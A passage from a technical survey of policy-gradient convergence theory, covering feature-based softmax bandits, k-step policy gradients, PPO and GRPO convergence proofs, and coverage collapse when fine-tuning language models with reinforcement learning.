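However, these errors are nearly equal partly because of the constant offset in the rewards. Subtracting 7.5 from every reward leaves the softmax gradient unchanged but reduces the error to 0.32 in Example 1 and 1.58 in Example 2. The subtraction also changes the outcome for NPG in the third assignment. This form of NPG fits the raw rewards and converges to the arm with the highest fitted reward, which is the best arm once 7.5 is subtracted.

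### Zero error and opposite outcomes

Examples 3 and 4 don't have this weakness, because a linear function of the features matches the rewards exactly in both:

| Arm | Features in Example 3 | Reward | Features in Example 4 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | (8, 0) | 12 | (8, 0) | 12 |
| Second | (4, 2) | 8 | (2, 5) | 8 |
| Worst | (2, 0) | 3 | (2, 1) | 4 |

Weights of 1.5 and 1 reproduce every reward in the table. Softmax policy gradient reaches the best arm from any start in Example 3, but it fails to do so from some starts in Example 4, whatever the step size.

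When the policy in Example 4 almost always pulls the second arm, the update mostly shifts probability from the worst arm to the second, as in the tabular three-arm bandit. In the tabular case, this leaves the best arm's logit almost unchanged, so the worst arm's probability shrinks toward zero and the best arm can eventually catch up. In Example 4, the same shift moves $\theta$ in the direction (0, 4), the difference between the two arms' features. This raises the second arm's logit by 20 units, the worst arm's by 4 and the best arm's by 0, so the best arm becomes less likely relative even to the worst. Near this corner, if the best arm is less than about a tenth as likely as the worst, it keeps falling behind and never recovers.

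In Example 3, the corresponding direction is (2, 2), which raises the best arm's logit the most, by 16 units, compared with 12 and 4 for the other arms.

### The reward-ordering condition

Lin and colleagues replace approximation error with a condition on ranking. Some weight vector $w$ must give the arms scores $\phi_a\cdot w$ in the same order as their rewards, however far the scores are from the rewards. In Example 1, $w=(-1,-1)$ gives scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which are in the right order. In Example 2, no weight vector works. Ranking the best arm above the second requires the second weight to be negative, and ranking the third above the fourth requires the first weight to be negative. With both weights negative, the second arm's score is negative and the third's is positive, so the third ranks above the second.

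Keeping the order isn't enough when there are several features. Example 4 keeps it perfectly and still fails. Mei and colleagues had combined it with a weaker condition on the features, which turned out not to guarantee convergence from every start. For three arms, Lin and colleagues require

$$(\phi_2-\phi_3)\cdot(\phi_1-\phi_3) > 0,$$

where arm 1 is the best and arm 3 the worst. This means that moving $\theta$ to favour the second arm over the worst also favours the best arm over the worst. The product is 12 in Example 3 and −4 in Example 4. With more arms, a similar inequality has to hold for many combinations of arms, and tabular features always satisfy it.

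If the rewards are distinct and both conditions hold, softmax policy gradient with exact gradients and a small enough step size converges to the best arm from any starting point. With sampled rewards, it also converges with probability one, and its error falls like $1/T$ for a small enough constant learning rate. The permitted learning rate can be tiny, about $5\times10^{-13}$ for Example 1 with rewards bounded by 9. Lin and colleagues also prove convergence for any constant learning rate under similar conditions, with an average error that eventually falls like $\log T/T$.

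These theorems cover only bandits. In an MDP, an action's value depends on what the policy does later, so the ranking of actions by value can change during training, as it does on Li and colleagues' chain. The features would have to suit every ranking that occurs during training, in every state that shares the parameters.

NPG has a simpler convergence condition in bandits. Mei and colleagues prove that it converges to the best arm if and only if the least-squares fit to the rewards ranks that arm first. Example 2 and the third assignment show that a set of features can work for one algorithm but not the other.

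### Following a changed policy for k steps

DeWeese and Qu keep the restricted policy class and change the objective. They attribute bad local optima like the one in the two-state example to the policy drawing each action independently. If $\theta$ rises from 0 to a tiny $\delta$, a run that goes right $m$ times has a probability of order $\delta^m$. The derivative at zero keeps only terms proportional to $\delta$, so among runs that go right, it includes only those that do so once. But going right helps only if the program then stays there.

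Their k-step policy gradient makes consecutive actions depend on each other. The program maintains a probability distribution over the deterministic policies in the class, which in the example are "always left" and "always right". It draws one, follows it for $k$ steps, and then draws again. A small increase in the probability of "always right" now adds runs with $k$ consecutive moves to the right:

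| $k$ | Cost from the left state of going right for $k$ steps, then left | Slope of the average cost at $\theta=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.80 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 5.84 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 5.07 | −1.1 |

Staying on the left costs 5. At $k=3$, crossing over still costs slightly more, but the saving for episodes that start on the right outweighs the difference, so the bad local optimum disappears.

For any class of deterministic policies, DeWeese and Qu prove a bound that holds at every stationary point of the k-step objective. A policy drawn from the final distribution has an expected cost within

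$$\frac{8\,\gamma^k g_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

of the best deterministic policy in the class, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. The bound needs neither closure nor a mismatch coefficient. Projected gradient descent and mirror descent approach this level at a rate of $1/T$, with a constant proportional to the smoothness of the k-step objective. The theorem assumes that this smoothness constant is finite but gives no formula for it.

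In the two-state example, the bound is $80\times0.8^k$. It is about 41 at $k=3$, where the method already works, and does not fall below the actual gap of 4.2 until $k=14$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and costs of at most 1 per step, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires $k=666$, several times the effective horizon.

The computation is large because the distribution covers whole policies instead of actions. If a policy sorts states into 20 groups and picks one of four actions for each group, there are $4^{20}$ deterministic policies, about a trillion. The projected gradient descent algorithm in the theorem stores a probability for each of them.

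DeWeese and Qu recommend estimating the value function and then simulating $k$ steps of a sampled policy, rather than computing the full $k$-step $Q$-function. The simulation takes one run if transitions are deterministic and many if they are random. A larger $k$ requires more computation for each estimate, and in the limit the method amounts to evaluating every policy separately. They test the method only on small examples, but propose using diffusion models to represent distributions over many policies.

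### Where the gated update fails

Sharing parameters can also worsen a method that works well with a table. Mei and Osband give an exact counterexample for their gated update.

An episode leads to state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and the policy then takes one action. Action $a_1$ gives a reward of 10 in $s_1$ and −100 in $s_2$, while $a_0$ always gives 0. The policy takes $a_1$ with the same probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ in both states, so its expected reward is $-45p$, which increases as $p$ falls towards 0. The plain gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $-45p(1-p)$, which is negative at every $p$ between 0 and 1, so plain gradient ascent moves $p$ towards 0.

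In its zero-temperature limit, the gated update keeps only actions that are better than the policy's average in their state. Action $a_1$ qualifies in $s_1$, and contributes $5p(1-p)^2$. In $s_2$ the gate removes the large penalty for $a_1$ and keeps only the advantage of $a_0$. That advantage is small when $p$ is small, because the policy already avoids most of the loss, and it contributes $-50p^2(1-p)$. The total is

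$$5p(1-p)(1-11p),$$

which is positive below $p=1/11$ and negative above it. The update therefore settles at $p=1/11$, with an expected reward of about −4.1, although the policy could get arbitrarily close to 0. Starting from $p=0.01$, it makes the harmful action about nine times as likely. At a temperature of 1, Mei and Osband find numerically that it settles near $p=0.116$, which is slightly worse.

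The failure requires shared parameters, an action that is good in one state and bad in another, and a gate that suppresses the larger of the two corrections. Mei and Osband see the example as limiting their theorems, but not as a reason to avoid the method with neural networks, since the method did better than the plain gradient in their digit-labelling experiment. They leave open whether the gated update can handle such conflicts when the program rarely visits the states involved.

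## Deep reinforcement learning and language-model training compared with the theory

The two dominant algorithms in practice are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Schulman and colleagues published PPO in 2017, and it became the default in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network computes the policy. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, adapts PPO to language models. Both build on REINFORCE, but neither is plain softmax policy gradient, and their changes break the assumptions of most of the convergence proofs.

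### How PPO and GRPO depart from gradient ascent

PPO collects a batch of experience with its current policy and then makes many updates on that batch. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that chose the actions. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $u$ between an action's new and old probabilities, and it clips the ratio to discourage large changes. For an action with estimated advantage $\hat A$, the objective is

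$$\min\big(u\,\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(u,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,\hat A\big).$$

With the common setting $\delta=0.2$, a good action stops contributing to the gradient once its probability is 20 percent above its old value. An action that gained exactly 20 percent per batch would take 72 batches to go from a probability of $10^{-6}$ to 0.5. The probability can rise by more than 20 percent in a batch, because the gradients of other actions can also increase it.

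The correction is also incomplete, as Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all actions up to that point in the episode and use the new policy's advantages. PPO uses a single ratio and the old policy's advantages. This adds bias but avoids a lot of noise, since the product of 1,000 ratios of 1.01 is about 21,000.

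PPO estimates advantages with a critic, here a second neural network, instead of computing them from exact values. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

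Every token in a response then receives the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call this a failure of credit assignment, because a correct step in a wrong solution gets the same penalty as the mistake. They measured the gradients of a language model learning school mathematics and found an effective rank of about 2 whether the groups had two, four or eight responses.

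Both algorithms usually run with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by a running average of that parameter's recent gradient size. With exact gradients and a table of logits, this division could cancel much of the factor $\pi(a)$ that slows learning for rare actions, but the running average may mostly measure noise when gradients are sampled. The lower bounds for softmax policy gradient assume a fixed step size, so they don't apply to Adam.

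### Omitted discounting

The policy gradient theorem gives a decision at step $k$ a weight of $\gamma^k$. Most implementations omit this weight but still discount rewards when they compute advantages. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) proved that the resulting update is not the gradient of any function.

The two-state example with a reward of 0.6 for stopping shows why. Let $p$ be the probability of continuing from $s_0$ and $q$ the probability of the right action in $s_1$, each with its own logit. With $\gamma=0.9$, the update without the weights is

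$$g_0 = p(1-p)(0.9\,q-0.6), \qquad g_1 = p\,q(1-q),$$

while the true gradient has an extra factor of 0.9 in $g_1$. For any gradient, the derivative of $g_0$ with respect to the second logit must equal the derivative of $g_1$ with respect to the first. Here they are $0.9\,p(1-p)q(1-q)$ and $p(1-p)q(1-q)$, so no objective has this update as its gradient.

Proofs that rely on an objective rising at every step therefore don't apply. Nota and Thomas also constructed an example in which the update converges to the worst possible policy under both the discounted and undiscounted objectives. Döring and colleagues keep the discount weights in their analysis but think that omitting them does no harm in practice. When $\gamma=1$, the usual choice for language models, the weights all equal 1, so omitting them has no effect.

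### How well sampled gradients matched true ones

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO and a related algorithm, using about 2,000 state-action pairs per update, and measured the gradients. Gradient estimates from batches of this size correlated poorly with each other and with an estimate from a far larger sample. The agreement was worse on harder tasks and later in training.

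The critics fitted their training targets well but estimated the policy's true values poorly. They still reduced the noise in the gradient, though much less than the true values would have. The clipped objective was also a poor guide to the true reward, and a step that improved one could make the other worse. The agents still learned to walk and run. These measurements are several years old and come from small networks, but they show that training can succeed far outside the conditions of the exact-gradient theorems.

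### Convergence proofs for PPO

Döring and colleagues treat PPO as gradient ascent with extra, slightly wrong steps. The first update on each batch follows the true policy gradient. Later updates have an error at most proportional to the distance the parameters have moved since the program collected the batch. If a run has $N$ batches, $K$ updates per batch, and exact values for all the quantities that PPO estimates, the smallest squared gradient norm is at most

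$$\frac{2\,(J^*-J_0)}{\eta NK}+\frac{\eta^2(K-1)(2K-1)M^2}{6},$$

where $J^*-J_0$ is the initial distance from the best achievable value and $M$ depends on the problem. Raising $K$ from 1 to 10 divides the first term by 10 without collecting new data, but raises the second from zero to $28.5\,\eta^2M^2$. Reusing data therefore helps when the step size is small. A second theorem covers sampled and reshuffled batches.

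The most complete model of PPO, in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026), includes a critic that learns alongside the policy. The bound contains error terms that more updates don't reduce, and these can be large. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, the score vectors and advantages have size at most 1, and the policy stays within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the one that collected the data. One term alone then makes the bound on the average squared gradient norm at least 340, although the squared norm can't exceed 1. Su and colleagues call their constants conservative and don't claim to cover PPO with arbitrary neural networks.

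In 2024, *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* proved global convergence for a variant of PPO. It gave a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ for neural networks but no rate for tabular policies. *Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) added a KL penalty and proved a linear rate, provided the steps on each batch are small enough in total. According to Döring and colleagues, this setting keeps action probabilities bounded away from zero, so the factor that makes softmax policy gradient slow can't become small.

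### Convergence proofs for GRPO

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that dividing by the standard deviation acts as an adaptive step size. If a question has one correct answer and the model finds it with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The objective curves less when the standard deviation is small, so larger steps are safe. Their bound for GRPO improves on the one for REINFORCE if the standard deviation, averaged over questions and updates, is below 0.4. For a single question, the standard deviation is below 0.4 when $p$ is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

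*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) analyses a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The variant's average update points along the true gradient, and the average squared gradient norm falls like $1/\sqrt T$. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the limit, the group mean works as well as a baseline that uses the policy's true value.

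In a bandit, GRPO can reach the optimum at a linear rate. *VSPO* (2026) proves this for an idealized update that uses exact average scores and divides them by each action's probability, much as NPG does. The number of updates is proportional to the ratio of the largest reward gap to the smallest.

| Work | Main assumptions | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| Döring and colleagues | Bounded, smooth score vectors; advantage estimates with bounded bias | PPO's gradient |
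| Su and colleagues | Action probabilities bounded below; a critic able to represent the true values; small KL divergence within each batch | PPO's gradient and critic, up to fixed errors |
| Ge and colleagues | Exact gradients; one correct answer per question; log-linear policy; no interaction between questions | GRPO's gradient |
| *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* | Smooth objective; bounded noise | The gradient of a GRPO variant |
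| *VSPO* | Bandit with exact average scores | GRPO's expected reward, to the optimum |

A small gradient doesn't imply success for a language model either. Ge and colleagues prove that a question's gradient has norm at most $2p(1-p)X$, where $p$ is the model's probability of answering correctly and $X$ measures the size of the features. The gradient is therefore tiny for questions that the model almost never answers correctly.

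### Why the number of states is the wrong measure

A language model chooses one token at a time, and its state is the prompt plus the tokens it has written so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible prefixes of 100 tokens. Even a bound that grows only linearly with the number of states is useless at this size. Su and colleagues make the same point about their own tabular result, which doesn't depend on the number of complete responses but still depends on the number of prefixes.

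It's more useful to treat a whole response as one action, which turns each prompt into a bandit with an enormous number of arms. A model that wrote random text would almost never produce a correct answer. A pretrained model may produce one in 1 of 10 or 1 of 1,000 attempts, and the number of possible wrong answers then hardly matters. With a table of logits and exact gradients, the number of updates needed to learn a rare correct answer is roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability $p$, as in the bandits with a bad start.

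*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that a prompt's expected gradient vanishes as the standard deviation of its reward under the model goes to zero, even if the expected reward is far from the best. The gradient is the average of $(r-\bar r)\nabla\log\pi$, so it can't be large if nearly all responses earn nearly the same reward. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model earns a 1 with probability $p=0.0001$, the standard deviation is about 0.01.

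Three of the seven datasets in a benchmark contained many prompts for which the reward had a very small standard deviation under the pretrained model, and reinforcement learning improved the reward less on these datasets. The best remedy tested was a short phase of supervised training on example answers, and examples for as few as 1 percent of the prompts could be enough.

GRPO's normalization weakens the effect when gradients are exact, because dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ changes a factor of about $p$ into about $\sqrt p$. The escort transform with power 2 gives the same improvement. With sampled groups, the normalization often doesn't help. If $p=0.01$, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so all their advantages are zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes augmenting such groups, which restores a training signal but biases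 the gradient. Its theorem guarantees only that training approaches a region around a stationary point, and the size of that region depends on the bias.

### Response coverage

Even a good starting probability may not last. In November 2026, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, asked which algorithms can turn a capable base model into a near-optimal one at a cost that depends on the base model's quality. They measure quality by response coverage,

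$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses}\mid x)}\right],$$

the expected number of attempts needed to produce a best response, averaged over prompts $x$. Lower values are better. The average is sensitive to hard prompts, since a success probability of $10^{-9}$ on one prompt in 1,000 makes it at least a million.

Simple sampling already achieves the desired scaling. A program can return a best response with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ by drawing roughly $\mathcal C/\varepsilon$ responses from the base model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE with exact gradients can be exponentially slower than this sampling method.

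Their example is a bandit with one prompt and a tabular softmax policy:

| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second best | $1-3\varepsilon$ | 1/3 |
| About $1/\varepsilon$ others | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The coverage cost is 6 at the start. The algorithm maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model, a common penalty in language-model training. For every $\varepsilon\le1/64$, every $\beta\ge0$ and every step size $\eta\le1/5$, the number of updates before the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and stays there is at least

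$$\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}}{630\,\eta\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

Without the penalty, the bound is even larger, $\frac{2}{315\,\eta}e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$. During training, the coverage cost rises from 6 to the order of $e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$, while the expected reward rises at every update. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

### How coverage collapses

The collapse starts as in the three-arm bandit, with the second-best response's logit rising faster because that response is twice as likely as the best. But each worthless response here has such a small probability that its logit barely falls. These responses lose probability mainly because the second-best response's logit rises, which also lowers the probability of the best response.

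The best response starts to catch up only when it is about $1/(6\varepsilon)$ times as likely as all the worthless ones together. This ratio grows by a fraction of order $\varepsilon$ for each unit that the second-best response's logit rises. That logit must therefore rise by an amount of order $1/\varepsilon$, and by then the best response's probability is exponentially small in $1/\varepsilon$.

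A KL penalty pulls the best response back towards its original probability. To allow a final error of $\varepsilon$, though, $\beta$ can be at most about $2\varepsilon$, so the pull is weak. It also grows with the distance $L$ that the log-probability has fallen, and its accumulated effect is of order $\varepsilon L^2$. Recovery begins when this reaches a constant, at $L$ of order $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. (These are rough estimates, but they reproduce both exponents in the theorem.)

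The collapse depends on the base model preferring a slightly worse response. If the best response started out at least as likely as every other, exact gradient ascent without a penalty would never make it less likely. Lattimore's bandit with two good arms and many bad ones has a similar trap, but noise must first put the wrong arm ahead.

The loss of reward in the theorem is also small. A policy that always gives the second-best response is only $3\varepsilon$ below the optimum, or 0.003 for $\varepsilon=0.001$. Huang and colleagues tested a milder version with 100 worthless responses, a gap of 0.2 between the good ones, and an initial probability of 1/16 for the best response. REINFORCE first reached a reward of 0.99 after 7,364 updates, a noticeable but not astronomical delay.

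### Resetting the reference policy

A strong penalty would prevent the collapse but would also keep the policy close to the base model. Huang and colleagues avoid this conflict by replacing the reference policy from time to time with the latest trained policy. Each round then has the target

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is a policy mirror descent step. If the program computed the step exactly, a best response would never become less likely, and the error after $T$ rounds would be at most $\beta\log\mathcal C_{\text{base}}/T$.

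Real training only approximates each target. Huang and colleagues prove that the final error is still at most $\beta\log(2\mathcal C_{\text{base}})/T$ if every round ends within a KL divergence of $1/(64\,\mathcal C_{\text{base}}T^2\log(eT))$ of its target. Under the same condition, the policy keeps at least half of the base model's probability of a best response throughout training on most prompts. For a coverage cost of 6, $\beta=1$ and an error of 0.01, the guarantee requires 249 rounds, each ending within a KL divergence of about $6\times10^{-9}$ of its target.

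To bound the number of gradient steps and samples needed for that accuracy, they assume a softmax policy over fixed features and a reward that is a linear function $\phi(x,y)\cdot\theta_\star$ of the same features. Each target is then another policy of the same kind, with parameters $\theta_t+\theta_\star/\beta$. They set $\beta$ to $B$, the product of the largest feature length and the length of $\theta_\star$. This makes the penalty strong enough to keep the current policy's probabilities within constant factors of the reference and the target during each round, so the gradient can't vanish far from the target. The total number of gradient steps is at most of order $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}B^3/\varepsilon^3$, up to logarithmic factors. The number of samples also grows with the number of features.

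The next table applies the bounds to the hard bandit, with a step size of 0.2 for REINFORCE:

| Target error $\varepsilon$ | REINFORCE with any KL penalty, at least | REINFORCE without a penalty, at least | Reference resets, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 16 | $2\times10^7$ |
| 0.001 | 680 | $4\times10^{25}$ | $2\times10^{10}$ |
| 0.0001 | $6\times10^{10}$ | $10^{270}$ | $2\times10^{13}$ |
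| 0.00001 | $5\times10^{34}$ | over $10^{2700}$ | $2\times10^{16}$ |

Resets provably beat a well-chosen fixed penalty only at very small errors. In the milder experiment, training reached a reward of 0.99 after 2,911 updates with a reset every 100 steps, and after 520 updates with a reset every 10.

The analysis covers a version of PPO without clipping and, if each round's optimization succeeds, one with clipping. It also covers methods like those used to train the Kimi language models, which fit changes in log-probability to rewards and use the latest policy as the reference. The theorem's clipping range is much wider than PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. It allows ratios from 0.14 to 7.4 when $\beta$ equals the largest reward. This clipping is meant to limit how much a few extreme ratios affect the estimates, and the theorem still requires the KL penalty.

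How long the reference stays fixed also matters. If the program resets it after every gradient step, the penalty has no effect, because the KL divergence has zero gradient at the reference. The update is then plain REINFORCE, and the lower bound applies again. Huang and colleagues note that implementations commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch. ProRL and DeepSeek-R1, two training procedures for reasoning models, instead reset the reference periodically, which is closer to the theorem's setting.

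### Training on older samples

Keeping the data fixed for longer can have a similar benefit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study REINFORCE with new samples drawn only once every $S$ gradient steps and no correction for the samples coming from an older policy. Between draws, the policy moves towards a fixed target, which is the old policy with each action's probability multiplied by its mean reward and renormalized.

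If a stage is long enough to reach the target, it multiplies the odds of the best action by the ratio of the rewards, however rare that action is. With rewards of 1 and 0.7, the ratio is 1.43, so raising the odds a thousandfold takes about 20 stages.

For $K$ actions and a starting probability $x$ for the best one, ordinary REINFORCE needs at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps as $x$ shrinks. With $S$ of order $1/x$, training on older samples needs only about $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. For three actions and $x=0.001$, the formulas give a million steps for REINFORCE and about 7,000 for training on older samples, ignoring constants. Both counts assume unlimited samples, and the theorem covers only bandits with positive rewards.

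Wang and colleagues address policies that start badly, while Huang and colleagues show that a policy can get worse even after a good start. In both cases, the remedy is to give the policy a fixed nearby target for many steps instead of always following the steepest increase in reward.

### What real training runs show

On an optimistic reading, pretraining gives language models starting points that avoid the worst cases. Many tasks support this reading because their rewards are only 1 or 0, which makes the expected reward on a prompt equal to the probability of a correct answer. With a separate table of logits for each prompt, exact gradients and small steps, training never lowers this probability, so coverage can't collapse. Huang and colleagues' example requires a response that earns partial credit, which a learned reward model might give.

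DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open procedures for training reasoning models, succeed without a KL penalty, which is also consistent with this interpretation. But a rise in average reward is weak evidence about coverage, because reward also rises throughout the collapse in Huang and colleagues' bandit.

On a pessimistic reading, the small constant $c$ reappears during training. A real model shares its parameters across prompts, so gains on common questions can lower the chance of solving rarer ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern consistent with this. Trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when both had many attempts. So training had lowered the probability of a correct answer on some problems.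 This shows a loss of coverage, but not the exponential delay that follows in the theorem.

Ge and colleagues' measurements on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters partly support each reading. Early in training, the gradients of different questions were nearly orthogonal, so learning one question should have interfered little with others. Later, the gradients became more aligned or opposed, which makes interference possible. In the smaller model, GRPO's normalization helped most in the middle of training, and in the larger one its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. These runs don't show whether the interference reduced coverage.

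ProRL reports that the KL penalty could come to dominate the objective and slow learning, and it resets the reference policy to counteract this. This slowdown comes from a penalty that is too strong, so it is not evidence of coverage collapse, which occurs when the penalty is too weak.

Huang and colleagues demonstrated the full collapse only in a small bandit. To test for it in a language model, researchers would have to track the probability of a correct answer on individual problems, even when that probability becomes very small. Detecting a fall to 0.0001 takes on the order of 10,000 sampled responses per problem at each checkpoint, far more than GRPO draws in each group during training.
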